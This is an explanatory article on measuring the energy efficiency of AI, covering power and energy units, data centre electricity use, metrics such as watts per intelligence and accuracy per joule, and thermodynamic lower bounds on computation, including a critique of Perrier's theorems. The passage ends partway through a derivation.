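# Watts per Unit of Intelligence: Measuring the Energy Efficiency of AI and Whether Scaling by Brute-Force Computation Can Last

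## Power, energy and the two questions about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as answering questions or writing software. They run on specialised chips that consume a lot of electricity, and their energy efficiency is how much work they do for the electricity they use. Most of the chips are in data centres, which are large buildings full of networked computers. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, around 1.5% of global generation. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes about a third of that, or 155 terawatt-hours, to AI-focused centres.

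Such numbers come up in two debates. The first is whether AI is becoming more efficient at each task. The second is whether the world can supply enough electricity for AI to keep improving the way it has so far. People often treat the two as one, and confusion over units makes this mistake easier to make.

### Watts, joules and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A device that draws one watt uses one joule of energy every second. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. *Measuring electricity*, from the US government's energy statistics agency (EIA), explains that people measure the output of power plants in gigawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 2-kilowatt heater running for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, because an hour has 3,600 seconds.

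IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, calls the mix-up between kilowatt and kilowatt-hour the most persistent confusion around the unit. It leads to wrong conclusions about AI, because a chip that draws more watts than its predecessor may still use less energy per answer if it finishes sooner or works on many answers at once. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when Nvidia's AI chips handled more requests at once, they drew more power but used less energy for each piece of text, in some cases only a third to a fifth as much as before.

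The distinction matters on the grid as well. ISO New England's *Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from a US grid operator, defines a generator's capacity as the most it can physically put out, in megawatts. A grid needs enough capacity for its worst hour, and for most of the year some of it stands unused. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes what follows. If US data centres cut their annual energy use by just 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid could recover 76 gigawatts of spare capacity. Anyone thinking only in watt-hours would dismiss a quarter of one percent. (Ostrovsky adds that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.)

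One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the 155 terawatt-hours for 2025 correspond to an average draw of about 18 gigawatts. By mid-2026, AI was drawing "tens of gigawatts", in Ostrovsky's words.

### What AI systems spend energy on

Developers train an AI model by running it on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to plan a trip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way, as does most of the field. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally produces an answer one token at a time.

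The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and one chatbot response at around 10¹⁴. A training run thus takes about as much computation as a trillion responses.

Training may not use most of AI's electricity, because models answer an enormous number of questions. Our World in Data judges that inference probably uses most of it, and points out that training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of AI's total for 2025. That comparison understates training's share because it covers only one final run. Developers also use computation for experiments and for models they never release, and Ostrovsky shows that final runs made up less than a quarter of research spending on computing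 at each of three companies. Inference may well still use more electricity than training, but companies rarely publish the energy they use for training, so the split is a guess.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps add tokens, and the energy of a response is the energy per token times the number of tokens. Chung and colleagues measured both in Qwen 3 32B, a model that runs with reasoning on or off. In ordinary conversation with reasoning off, it produced an average of 627 tokens per response at 0.151 joules each, or 95 joules. On hard problems with reasoning on, it produced 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules each, or about 2,200 joules, 23 times as much. Each token took more energy because long responses fill up the chip's memory, so it can process fewer at a time. The questions also differed between the two workloads, so the 23-fold increase isn't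 due to reasoning alone.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. One user request can set off dozens of calls to the model, and at each call the model processes a growing record of the work so far. The final answer may be only two lines long, but *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, points out that the energy used depends on all the tokens the model processes.

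### Chip, server, building

The accounting boundary is the point where electricity is measured, and the measured energy use of the same answer from the same model varies with this choice. A meter on the chip records the energy of the AI computation itself. A meter on the server's power supply also counts the ordinary processors and memory that keep the chip busy. A meter where the building joins the grid counts everything else too, including cooling, losses in power conversion, and servers kept idle in case demand surges.

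Data center operators measure energy overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overhead add 10% to the energy the computing equipment uses.

The choice of method can more than double the figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025), reports the energy used by the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant. A narrow method that counts only the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours, while a full one that extends to the building gives 0.24. Most of that gap comes from the boundary. The chips alone come to 0.14 watt-hours in the full accounting, and the narrow method gives less for them partly because, as Bahi notes, it samples busy machines in the most efficient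 data centres.

Published estimates of AI's energy use differ in what they count. Of the 132 that Bahi classified, 127 include the chips, 112 include the rest of the server, 94 fully include the data center's overhead, and one fully includes idle machines. None of the per-task estimates includes the energy used to manufacture the hardware. Estimates for one chatbot answer vary a hundredfold. Bahi attributes this mostly to differences in what is counted and in the unit of work, which may be a short reply in one study and a long chain of reasoning in another. Bahi's data suggest that differences in what is counted explain the smaller part of the spread. Estimates for a short answer still vary by a factor of 100 after Bahi adjusts them all to count the same things, because they describe models of very different sizes and use different methods. Five estimates for comparable large commercial systems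 agree to within a factor of 1.8.

Worldwide totals have the same problem. For 2025, S&P Global puts data centres' electricity use at about 788 terawatt-hours, some 60% above the International Energy Agency's figure of 485. Only S&P's figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which Our World in Data thinks could explain almost two-thirds of the difference.

### Total power as a product

One identity ties the energy of single tasks to the load on the grid:

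total power = tasks per second × energy per task

Multiplying tasks per second by joules per task gives joules per second, or watts. For a service that does several kinds of task, total power is the sum of the products for each kind, plus the power used for training. The formula is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its inputs.

Dividing tasks per second by power gives tasks per joule. A data centre that can't get more power from its grid can therefore serve twice as many people if it halves the energy per task. Chung and colleagues say many AI data centres now face this limit.

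Bahi notes that 24 watt-hours per person per day, across a billion people, is an average draw of one gigawatt. A billion short chatbot answers a day, at 0.34 watt-hours each, would draw only about 14 megawatts. If each of a billion people instead asked for twenty short answers and gave ten jobs to an agent every day, the draw would be about 63 gigawatts, close to the projected average for all the world's data centres in 2026. The 63-gigawatt result assumes 150 watt-hours per agent job, a figure based on one analyst's own usage logs and assumed energy use per token, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

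An AI service's total power use can rise even as the service becomes more efficient. For example, a hypothetical service that handles 10,000 tasks a second at 3,600 joules each draws 36 megawatts. If better chips and software cut the energy per task tenfold while use grows thirtyfold, total power triples to 108 megawatts.

| Case | Tasks per second | Average energy per task | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
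| Start | 10,000 | 3,600 J | 36 MW |
| Energy per task falls tenfold, use grows thirtyfold | 300,000 | 360 J | 108 MW |
| Simple tasks cost a tenth, use grows threefold, one task in ten goes to an agent | 30,000 | 3,924 J | 118 MW |

This company's engineers can truthfully report a 90% energy saving per task while the local utility reports a tripled load. In the last row, use grows only threefold, but power still more than triples because a tenth of the tasks are now agent jobs, each needing a hundred times the energy of a simple task. The average task uses more energy than at the start, although a simple task uses a tenth of the energy it did. A hundredfold difference is a fairly modest assumption, since the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of generating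 simple text.

Real figures roughly fit this pattern. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres still rose 50% in 2025. If the tenfold fall had applied to everything those centres did, their workload would have grown about fifteenfold. Major providers reported only about three times as many active users, so the average user would have had to request far more tasks or much heavier ones. This estimate is rough because the centres also train models and not every server became ten times more efficient in a year. It also doesn't show whether efficiency gains caused the growth in use (the rebound effect) or whether use would have grown anyway.

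### Efficiency, supply and the meaning of "sustainable"

Whether AI is becoming more efficient per task depends only on the energy used per task. A fair test holds the kind of task, the accounting boundary and the quality of the result fixed. Quality complicates the comparison because a wrong answer that used little energy saves nothing if the user has to ask again. Researchers have therefore tried to relate energy or power to success, and *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes its title from one such measure.

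Whether supply can support continued scaling depends on how AI's total power demand compares with what power plants, grids, chip factories and investors can provide. Efficiency gains help, but they don't guarantee that supply will be sufficient. In the same overview, the IEA describes per-task efficiency gains without precedent in the history of energy and a scramble for electricity and grid connections. Conversely, if people's use of AI levelled off, supply could be ample even without further efficiency gains.

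Supply is a worry because AI has improved through brute-force scaling, which means relying mainly on more computation. For most of the past decade this meant larger training runs. More recently, as Bengio and colleagues describe, developers have also gained a good deal by letting models compute for longer on each question. The alternative is better methods, which get more out of the same computation. Developers pursue both at once, so "brute-force scaling" describes an emphasis. Still, the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky, who finds that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings from better hardware and software.

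Whether this is "sustainable" depends on which of four meanings is intended. One is that it is physically possible. Ostrovsky writes that, on current trends, AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of US industry in 2025. No law of physics rules out a load that large.

Asking whether scaling can last can mean asking whether companies can afford it. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little next to the chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. That argument addresses only the cost of electricity. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA warns that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building now depends partly on investor confidence.

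A plan can be possible and affordable but still not be buildable in time. Grid connections are slow, gas turbines are scarce, and the IEA expects a shortage of fast memory for AI chips to continue until at least the end of 2027. The last meaning is environmentally acceptable, and the answer there depends on whether one looks at global or local effects. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of the global electricity sector's emissions by then. People who live beside a site may care more about the pollution from its chimneys.

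The four can conflict at a single site. Gas turbines let xAI bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, far sooner than a company could expect if it waited for the grid. In Memphis, Tennessee, the company used turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data centre. In an analysis for *Time*, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

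## How energy per unit of intelligence has been defined

An efficiency figure requires measuring both the energy a system uses and how well it does its work. Energy is easier to measure, and researchers disagree about how to measure performance. Proposals since 2025 also differ on whether to divide by power or by energy, and that choice alone can change which of two systems is rated more efficient.

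### Watts per intelligence

Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney, who wrote *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, built on an older attempt to put intelligence into a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes actions and gets observations and rewards back. An environment is whatever hands out the rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or an exam. The score of an agent π is a sum over every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

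Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list of results would reproduce them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

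A specialized system scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a high reward in chess, but chess has a tiny weight, and it would earn little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The score can be approximated, however. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that uses randomly sampled programs as environments, and the agents that the researchers expected to be smarter scored higher.

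Perrier swaps the infinite sum for a finite one:

I = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is performance on one task, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and each w is a weight for that task's difficulty. Watts per intelligence is then

Φ = P / I = E / (τ × I)

where P is average power, E is energy and τ is the length of the time interval. Lower is better. Suppose a system drawing 300 watts scores 0.8 on an easy task of weight 1 and 0.4 on a hard task of weight 3. Its total is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 points, and Φ is 150 watts per point. The result describes a program and its hardware together, because a slower chip finishes fewer tasks in the same interval. Most of Perrier's paper goes on to derive lower bounds on Φ from thermodynamics.

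### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

Perrier did not specify the tasks and took no measurements. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and the company Together AI, asked whether small models on personal computers could take over some of the data centres' work. They needed quantities they could measure, so they defined four ratios, for all of which higher values are better.

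| Ratio | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt (IPW) | average accuracy ÷ average power |
| Accuracy per joule | average accuracy ÷ average energy per question |
| Perplexity per watt | 1 ÷ (average perplexity × average power) |
| Perplexity per joule | 1 ÷ (average perplexity × average energy per question) |

Accuracy is 1 or 0 on each question. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so another model judges whether the response is at least as good as one from a much larger model. In their blog post, also called *Intelligence Per Watt*, the researchers call accuracy an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

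Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity needs no marking scheme and captures small improvements that a right-or-wrong score would miss, but a model that predicts text well can still fail at a user's task.

The inverse of accuracy per joule, energy per correct answer, is useful. It includes the energy used on wrong answers, so it resembles energy per successful goal, the corresponding measure for agents.

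The watt and joule versions can disagree. Take two systems that both answer 80% of questions correctly, one slow and frugal, the other fast and power-hungry:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 W | 400 W |
| Time per question | 50 s | 5 s |
| Energy per question | 5,000 J | 2,000 J |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Accuracy per kilojoule | 16 points | 40 points |
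| Energy per correct answer | 6,250 J | 2,500 J |

System A is four times better than system B per watt, but B is 2.5 times better per joule. A small computer that overheats above 150 watts can run only A. B is the better choice for anyone paying for the electricity or using a battery.

A data centre that can't get more power should prefer B as well, even though its limit is in watts. With 400 kilowatts, it could run 4,000 copies of A, which would answer 80 questions a second in total, or 1,000 copies of B, which would answer 200. Accuracy per watt doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out speed.

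Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend the per-watt figure for devices limited by heat and the per-joule figure for energy budgets. In their measurements, all four ratios ranked systems in much the same order, so a reversal like the one above is possible but not the rule. However, newer chips improved accuracy per watt 1.7-fold and accuracy per joule 5.9-fold, because they also finish sooner, while better models improved both 3.1-fold. The choice of ratio therefore affects whether chips or models appear to have contributed more to progress.

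### Bits per joule for learning and control

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure in bits how much a system learns and how much influence it can have, and divide each by energy, rather than scoring finished tasks.

For learning they use epiplexity, a term introduced in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. A page of random digits contains a lot of information in the classical sense, because nobody can predict the next digit, but it has nothing to learn. A page of multiplication tables is the opposite, because a short rule generates all of it.

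In the ideal version, some hidden facts Z govern the environment. Acquired epiplexity is the number of bits about Z that the system's memory holds after an episode and did not hold before. If a robot knows that it is in one of 16 equally likely mazes and works out which, it has acquired 4 bits. If that took 200 joules, its epiplexity per joule is 0.02 bits.

Nobody can write down Z outside such toy cases, so Takahashi and Hayashi use compression instead, on the principle that a model that has learned more about language can encode text in fewer bits. In their example, the public language model Pythia 410M needs 3.44 bits per token and the larger Pythia 1B needs 2.98, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving was roughly 0.1 bits per extra joule. But the number of tokens is arbitrary, and using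 two billion tokens of the same kind would double the result to 0.2. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the result depends on conventions, and they intend it for comparisons that hold those conventions fixed.

For control they use empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. It measures, in bits, how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about and tell apart. If nothing the agent does makes a difference, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can steer to any of eight distinguishable positions, it has 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. Empowerment per joule is the highest ratio of bits to expected energy that any way of choosing actions can achieve. If every action uses 6 joules, the agent with eight reachable positions has 0.5 bits per joule.

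Empowerment measures the options available to a robot, so its value in bits is the same whether good or bad software steers the robot. The ratio also becomes misleading when an action uses almost no energy, because a robot that merely waits while its surroundings change can appear to control them, which makes the ratio very high. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to state the energy of doing nothing separately, along with the accounting boundary, time horizon and sensor resolution. They prefer a curve of empowerment against energy budget to a single ratio as the main result. They also want bits per second reported beside bits per joule, because a system can look efficient simply by running very slowly.

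These two measures suit robots, where perception and movement draw on the same battery. They are less useful for measuring how much energy a system needs to do a given amount of successful work because, as Takahashi and Hayashi concede, a system can acquire a lot of structure and still fail at its goals.

### What a single ratio hides

All these ratios depend on what goes into the score, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems even when the systems stay the same. Suppose each draws 100 watts. The first scores 0.9 on writing and 0.1 on mathematics, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. If writing counts for three quarters of the total, the first needs 143 watts per point and the second needs 190. If mathematics counts for three quarters, the first needs 333 and the second needs 174.

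Legg and Hutter's formula sets the weights by complexity, so nobody picks them directly, but they still depend on the programming language. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program, which varies with the language, or more exactly with the "reference machine" that runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this choice can nearly reverse the scores. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score by construction, but measured with a different, maliciously chosen reference machine, it scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any agent that a computer could run can be made to score close to the maximum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less account for almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The weights in Perrier's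 finite list are easy to see, but somebody still has to choose them.

Accuracy also has no natural unit. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but raises accuracy divided by energy by only about 1% if energy use stays the same. The zero point is also a problem, because guessing on a four-option exam scores about 25%. In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 small language models on medical exam questions and recorded the electricity each used. The fourth column below shows accuracy divided by energy for five of these models before any extra training on medical questions. The last column counts only accuracy above the approximate guessing level of 25%.

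| Model | Accuracy | Energy (kWh) | Points per kWh | Points above guessing per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 24.89% | 0.015 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.69% | 0.012 | 3,400 | 1,300 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.87% | 0.022 | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.59% | 0.038 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.73% | 0.077 | 970 | 650 |

Qwen3-14B is the most accurate of the 13 models but has the lowest ratio of accuracy to energy. Gemma-3-270M's ratio is well above Qwen's, although it does no better than chance. A random number generator would beat every model in the table on this measure, because it would get 25% using almost no energy. Subtracting chance accuracy from each model's score corrects this. Gemma then no longer scores above zero, and first place moves from the 1-billion-weight Llama to the 3-billion-weight one.

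Another problem with Φ is that it falls the longer a system is measured. Suppose system A from the earlier example answers questions one after another at 100 watts, earning an average of 0.8 points every 50 seconds. Φ is 125 watts per point over 50 seconds, 62.5 over 100 seconds, and 1.7 over an hour, because the total score keeps growing while the power stays the same. Using average accuracy instead of total score would hold Φ at 125, but Φ would then not reflect how quickly the system answers.

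In *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, Perrier (2026) narrows this down by tying τ to one pass through a benchmark and comparing systems at equal intelligence scores. The comparison still depends on whether both systems get the same τ. If each gets 50 seconds for one question, B works for 5 seconds and then idles. Assuming idling takes no power, B averages 40 watts and its Φ is 50, much better than A's 125. If τ includes only the time each system is running, B's Φ is 500. Energy divided by score avoids this problem. It is 6,250 joules per point for A and 2,500 for B over any stretch of steady work.

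### Reporting a frontier instead

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, plot score against energy rather than combining them into one number, because the ratio can favour systems that use little energy but perform poorly. They use the plot to find the efficiency frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system in the comparison does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

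Of the 82 model set-ups in the main comparison, 21 were on a frontier of score against energy. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning switched on was not on one. It scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours. Because Gemma scored higher and used less energy, it was the better choice on those tests however score and energy are weighted, which a single ratio of the two can't establish.

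The frontier also gives sensible results for the medical models. It excludes Gemma-3-270M, since Llama-3.2-1B was more accurate and used less energy. It includes Qwen3-14B, because none of the other models in its group of 13 matched its accuracy. But whether a model is on the frontier depends on which other models are compared. Sudhi and colleagues also trained each model further on medical questions, after which the smaller Qwen3-8B was more accurate than the original Qwen3-14B and used less energy.

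Sudhi and colleagues object mainly that a frontier gives no guidance about models that narrowly miss it. Qwen3-4B scored 68.56% using 0.040 kilowatt-hours, just behind Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.59% using 0.038. A buyer might reasonably pick either, yet the frontier excludes Qwen3-4B just as it would a far worse model. They prefer to rate each model by its distance from an ideal point of high accuracy and low energy, which puts these two in the same class. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) suggests measuring the distance to the frontier itself. Either distance requires a common scale for accuracy and energy, which reintroduces the weighting that the frontier avoids. Distances seem more useful as a supplement to the plot than as a replacement.

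Drawing a frontier still requires choosing which benchmarks to score and which energy to count. Yang and Armour average seven benchmarks with equal weight, and a different seven could produce a different frontier. They also leave out the energy used in training, which *Artificial Agency Program* argues should be counted for a large model. Training adds less energy per answer the more people use the model. Training Grok 4 took 0.31 terawatt-hours. Spread over a trillion answers, that would add 0.31 watt-hours to each, more than Google reports for a median Gemini prompt. Over a hundred trillion answers, it would be negligible.

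Single ratios are still useful in some cases. When two chips run the same model and produce answers of the same quality, the score cancels out and the ratio compares only energy use. Perrier's rule of matching intelligence scores works on the same principle. A ratio can also track progress on a fixed set of tasks over several years, if the accuracy is reported next to it.

Energy per correct answer is a meaningful measure by itself when answers are easy to check, as with software that must pass a set of tests. A weak system that succeeds one time in five at 100 joules a try needs an average of 500 joules per success, while a strong one that succeeds four times in five at 1,000 joules a try needs 1,250. The weak system is the better choice, provided that each retry has an independent chance of success. If it fails on the same hard problems every time, retrying will not solve them.

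## What thermodynamics says about the minimum energy of intelligent computation

Comparing two systems' test scores and energy use shows which is more efficient, but not how efficient any system could be. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, sets a minimum energy for computing steps that destroy information. Several researchers have tried to extend that minimum to intelligence as a whole, which requires assumptions that don't come from physics.

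### The Landauer limit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. The bit could be in either of two states before erasure but only one afterwards. Physicists measure this uncertainty as entropy, which for W equally likely states is k_B ln W, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k_B ln 2 to zero.

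By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k_B ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. It follows that Q/T is at least k_B ln 2, or

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reports for a median Gemini prompt would be enough to erase about 3 × 10²³ bits. Cooling the computer with liquid nitrogen lowers the limit less than fivefold, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), and even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saves.

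A more general form covers any computation that discards its inputs. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, write it as

minimum heat = k_B T ln 2 × (H_in − H_out)

where H_in and H_out are the uncertainty of the inputs and outputs in bits. An AND gate, a basic part of a computer chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, H_in is 2 bits and H_out is 0.81, so the gate destroys 1.19 bits. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, destroys nothing because the output reveals the input. The Landauer limit sets no minimum for it.

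Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012. They used a laser to trap a microscopic glass bead in water so that it could rest in either of two places, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. They then erased this one-bit memory by moving the bead to the same place wherever it had started. When they did this more slowly, the average heat per erasure fell towards k_B T ln 2 and levelled off there. The experiment confirms the limit for a single erased bit but doesn't show how many bits an intelligent system has to erase.

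### Perrier's lower bound

Perrier's bound combines the Landauer limit with Φ, the ratio of power to task score. The derivation in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* starts from

E = F × N × c

E is the energy a system uses over an interval of τ seconds, and c is the Landauer limit, k_B T ln 2. N is the smallest number of irreversible bit operations that the program needs for its tasks. F is the overhead factor, which covers everything that makes real hardware worse than the limit, such as moving data between processor and memory. This first line can't be wrong, because F is simply E divided by N × c. (Perrier introduces N as a number of operations per unit time, but the formula only works if N is the total over the interval.)

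The next line is an assumption:

I ≤ α × N

I is the task score, and α is the most score that one irreversible operation can yield. Power is E/τ, so

Φ = P / I ≥ (F × N × c / τ) / (α × N) = cF / (ατ)

N cancels, and the algebra is correct. The units also work, because joules per operation, divided by points per operation and by seconds, gives watts per point. According to this result, engineers can lower the minimum by reducing F, and programmers by raising α.

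Nobody has measured α. Suppose a program needs 10¹⁵ irreversible operations to score 2 points in 50 seconds, on hardware with an overhead factor of a billion. It uses 2,870 joules, an average of 57 watts, so Φ is 29 watts per point. The only α we can calculate from these figures is 2 points divided by 10¹⁵ operations. With that α, the theorem's lower bound is 29 watts per point, the same as the measured value. To find out whether a better program could use only 5 watts per point, we would need an α that holds for every possible program, and Perrier doesn't derive one.

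### Whether thinking has to destroy information

There may be no such α. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run without erasing anything. The program keeps a log of whatever it would normally overwrite. When it reaches the answer, it copies the answer into blank memory, then runs backwards, undoing the log until the memory that held it is blank again. Only the input and the answer remain.

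General methods for making a program reversible can square the memory it needs or make its running time grow exponentially, though compromises between the two exist. Particular problems can require much less extra memory or time. Demaine and colleagues analyse the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. For a thousand places, the reversible version erases nothing and takes about as long as the ordinary one, but needs roughly a thousand times the memory. Another method erases roughly a hundredth as much information as the ordinary algorithm and uses about the same memory, but takes roughly ten times as long.

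This undermines I ≤ αN. The reversible program gives the same answers, so I stays the same while N can fall to zero, at which point the inequality fails for any fixed α. Perrier derives a special case for what the paper calls the reversible limit, but that case only sets F to 1 and keeps the N erasures, which Bennett's method removes.

Perrier defends this by arguing that intelligence requires planning and forgetting. To plan, an agent imagines several futures and merges them into one decision, and if its memory is limited, it has to overwrite old contents. Perrier argues that the agent can't undo these operations without extra resources, even if every microscopic step could in principle run backwards.

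The argument about planning is weak, because merging many possibilities into one choice destroys information only if the program discards the alternatives instead of reversing its steps. Breadth-first search, a textbook planning method, explores every position reachable in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on. Demaine and colleagues list a reversible version that erases nothing and needs about the same time and memory as the ordinary one.

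The need to erase memory is a better argument for a minimum energy, and Takahashi and Hayashi make it precise. They consider an agent that copies n bits about its environment into n bits of blank memory. Copying into blank memory is reversible, so an agent that works slowly enough can release as little heat as one likes. But something had to blank the memory first, and once it is full the agent must erase something to learn more. If we count the heat from erasure, the minimum is again k_B T ln 2 per newly stored bit, averaged over many rounds.

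The minimum energy needed to erase memory supports a weaker claim than Perrier's. An agent must use at least that much energy for each bit of memory it reuses, but it could take trillions of reversible steps between erasures. This minimum also gives no reason to expect the score to rise in proportion to the bits erased. Perrier acknowledges that the work assumes the link between intelligence and irreversibility and that its generality is unclear.

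Xu and Li (2025) make a stronger version of the same assumption in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, claiming that conveying information without loss must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat per bit. But a lossless mapping can be reversed, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for reversible operations. Their argument treats writing a bit as equivalent to erasing one, which is true only if the new bit overwrites existing information.

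### The second theorem

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* also contains an upper bound on I/P, the inverse of Φ. It concerns a system whose state changes from x to y over the interval τ:

I / P ≤ (1/τ) × [log(1/p) − K(x|y)] + log(1/δ)

Here p is the probability of that change, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that reconstructs the old state from the new one. The bound should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound were right, a system's efficiency would depend on how hard its past is to reconstruct, which would be a much more informative result than the first theorem.

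The printed proof doesn't establish it. The proof writes ΔK for the number of irreversible bits in the change and uses two inequalities:

I ≤ α × ΔK

P ≥ ΔK × k_B T ln 2 / τ

Dividing the first by the second cancels ΔK and leaves

I / P ≤ ατ / (k_B T ln 2)

This is the first theorem inverted, with F equal to 1. The probability and the complexity term no longer appear. The proof then estimates ΔK from those two quantities, but only from below, and a lower bound on ΔK can't give an upper bound on I.

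The units of the printed inequality don't match either. The left side is in points per watt, while on the right the first term is in bits per second and the second is in bits. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds makes the left side 60 times smaller and the first term on the right 60 times larger, but leaves the last term unchanged. Whether the inequality holds can therefore depend on the unit of time, which can't be true of a physical law. The version with ατ doesn't have this problem.

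A third theorem, on how much intelligence a system gains from the energy it spends restructuring itself, relies on the same proof. The same division gives a gain of at most α/(k_B T ln 2) points per joule, again without the complexity term. A different proof might establish these theorems, but as printed they add nothing to the first.

### Running a system and adapting it

Perrier's second paper, from April 2026, does not use α. Its lower bound on Φ is F × N × c/(τ × I), with the number of operations and the score as separate inputs. The paper also separates the energy of running a system from the energy of adapting it, which includes training and repair. Each has its own overhead factor, since a company may train a model in a data centre and run it on a phone.

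The paper is about structures that survive repeated use and reduce the number of irreversible operations needed for a whole class of tasks. Perrier compares them to catalysts in chemistry. A table of memorised answers doesn't qualify, because it doesn't help with new questions. The first result is that a structure containing μ bits of information about the class of tasks can reduce the number of irreversible operations by a factor of at most about 2^μ. Ten bits therefore allow a reduction of at most roughly a thousandfold. Perrier proves this in a model where the work doubles with each extra bit of the solution method that the system has to discover.

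The second result is about what it costs to put that information there:

adaptation energy ≥ F × c × (μ − information already in the training data)

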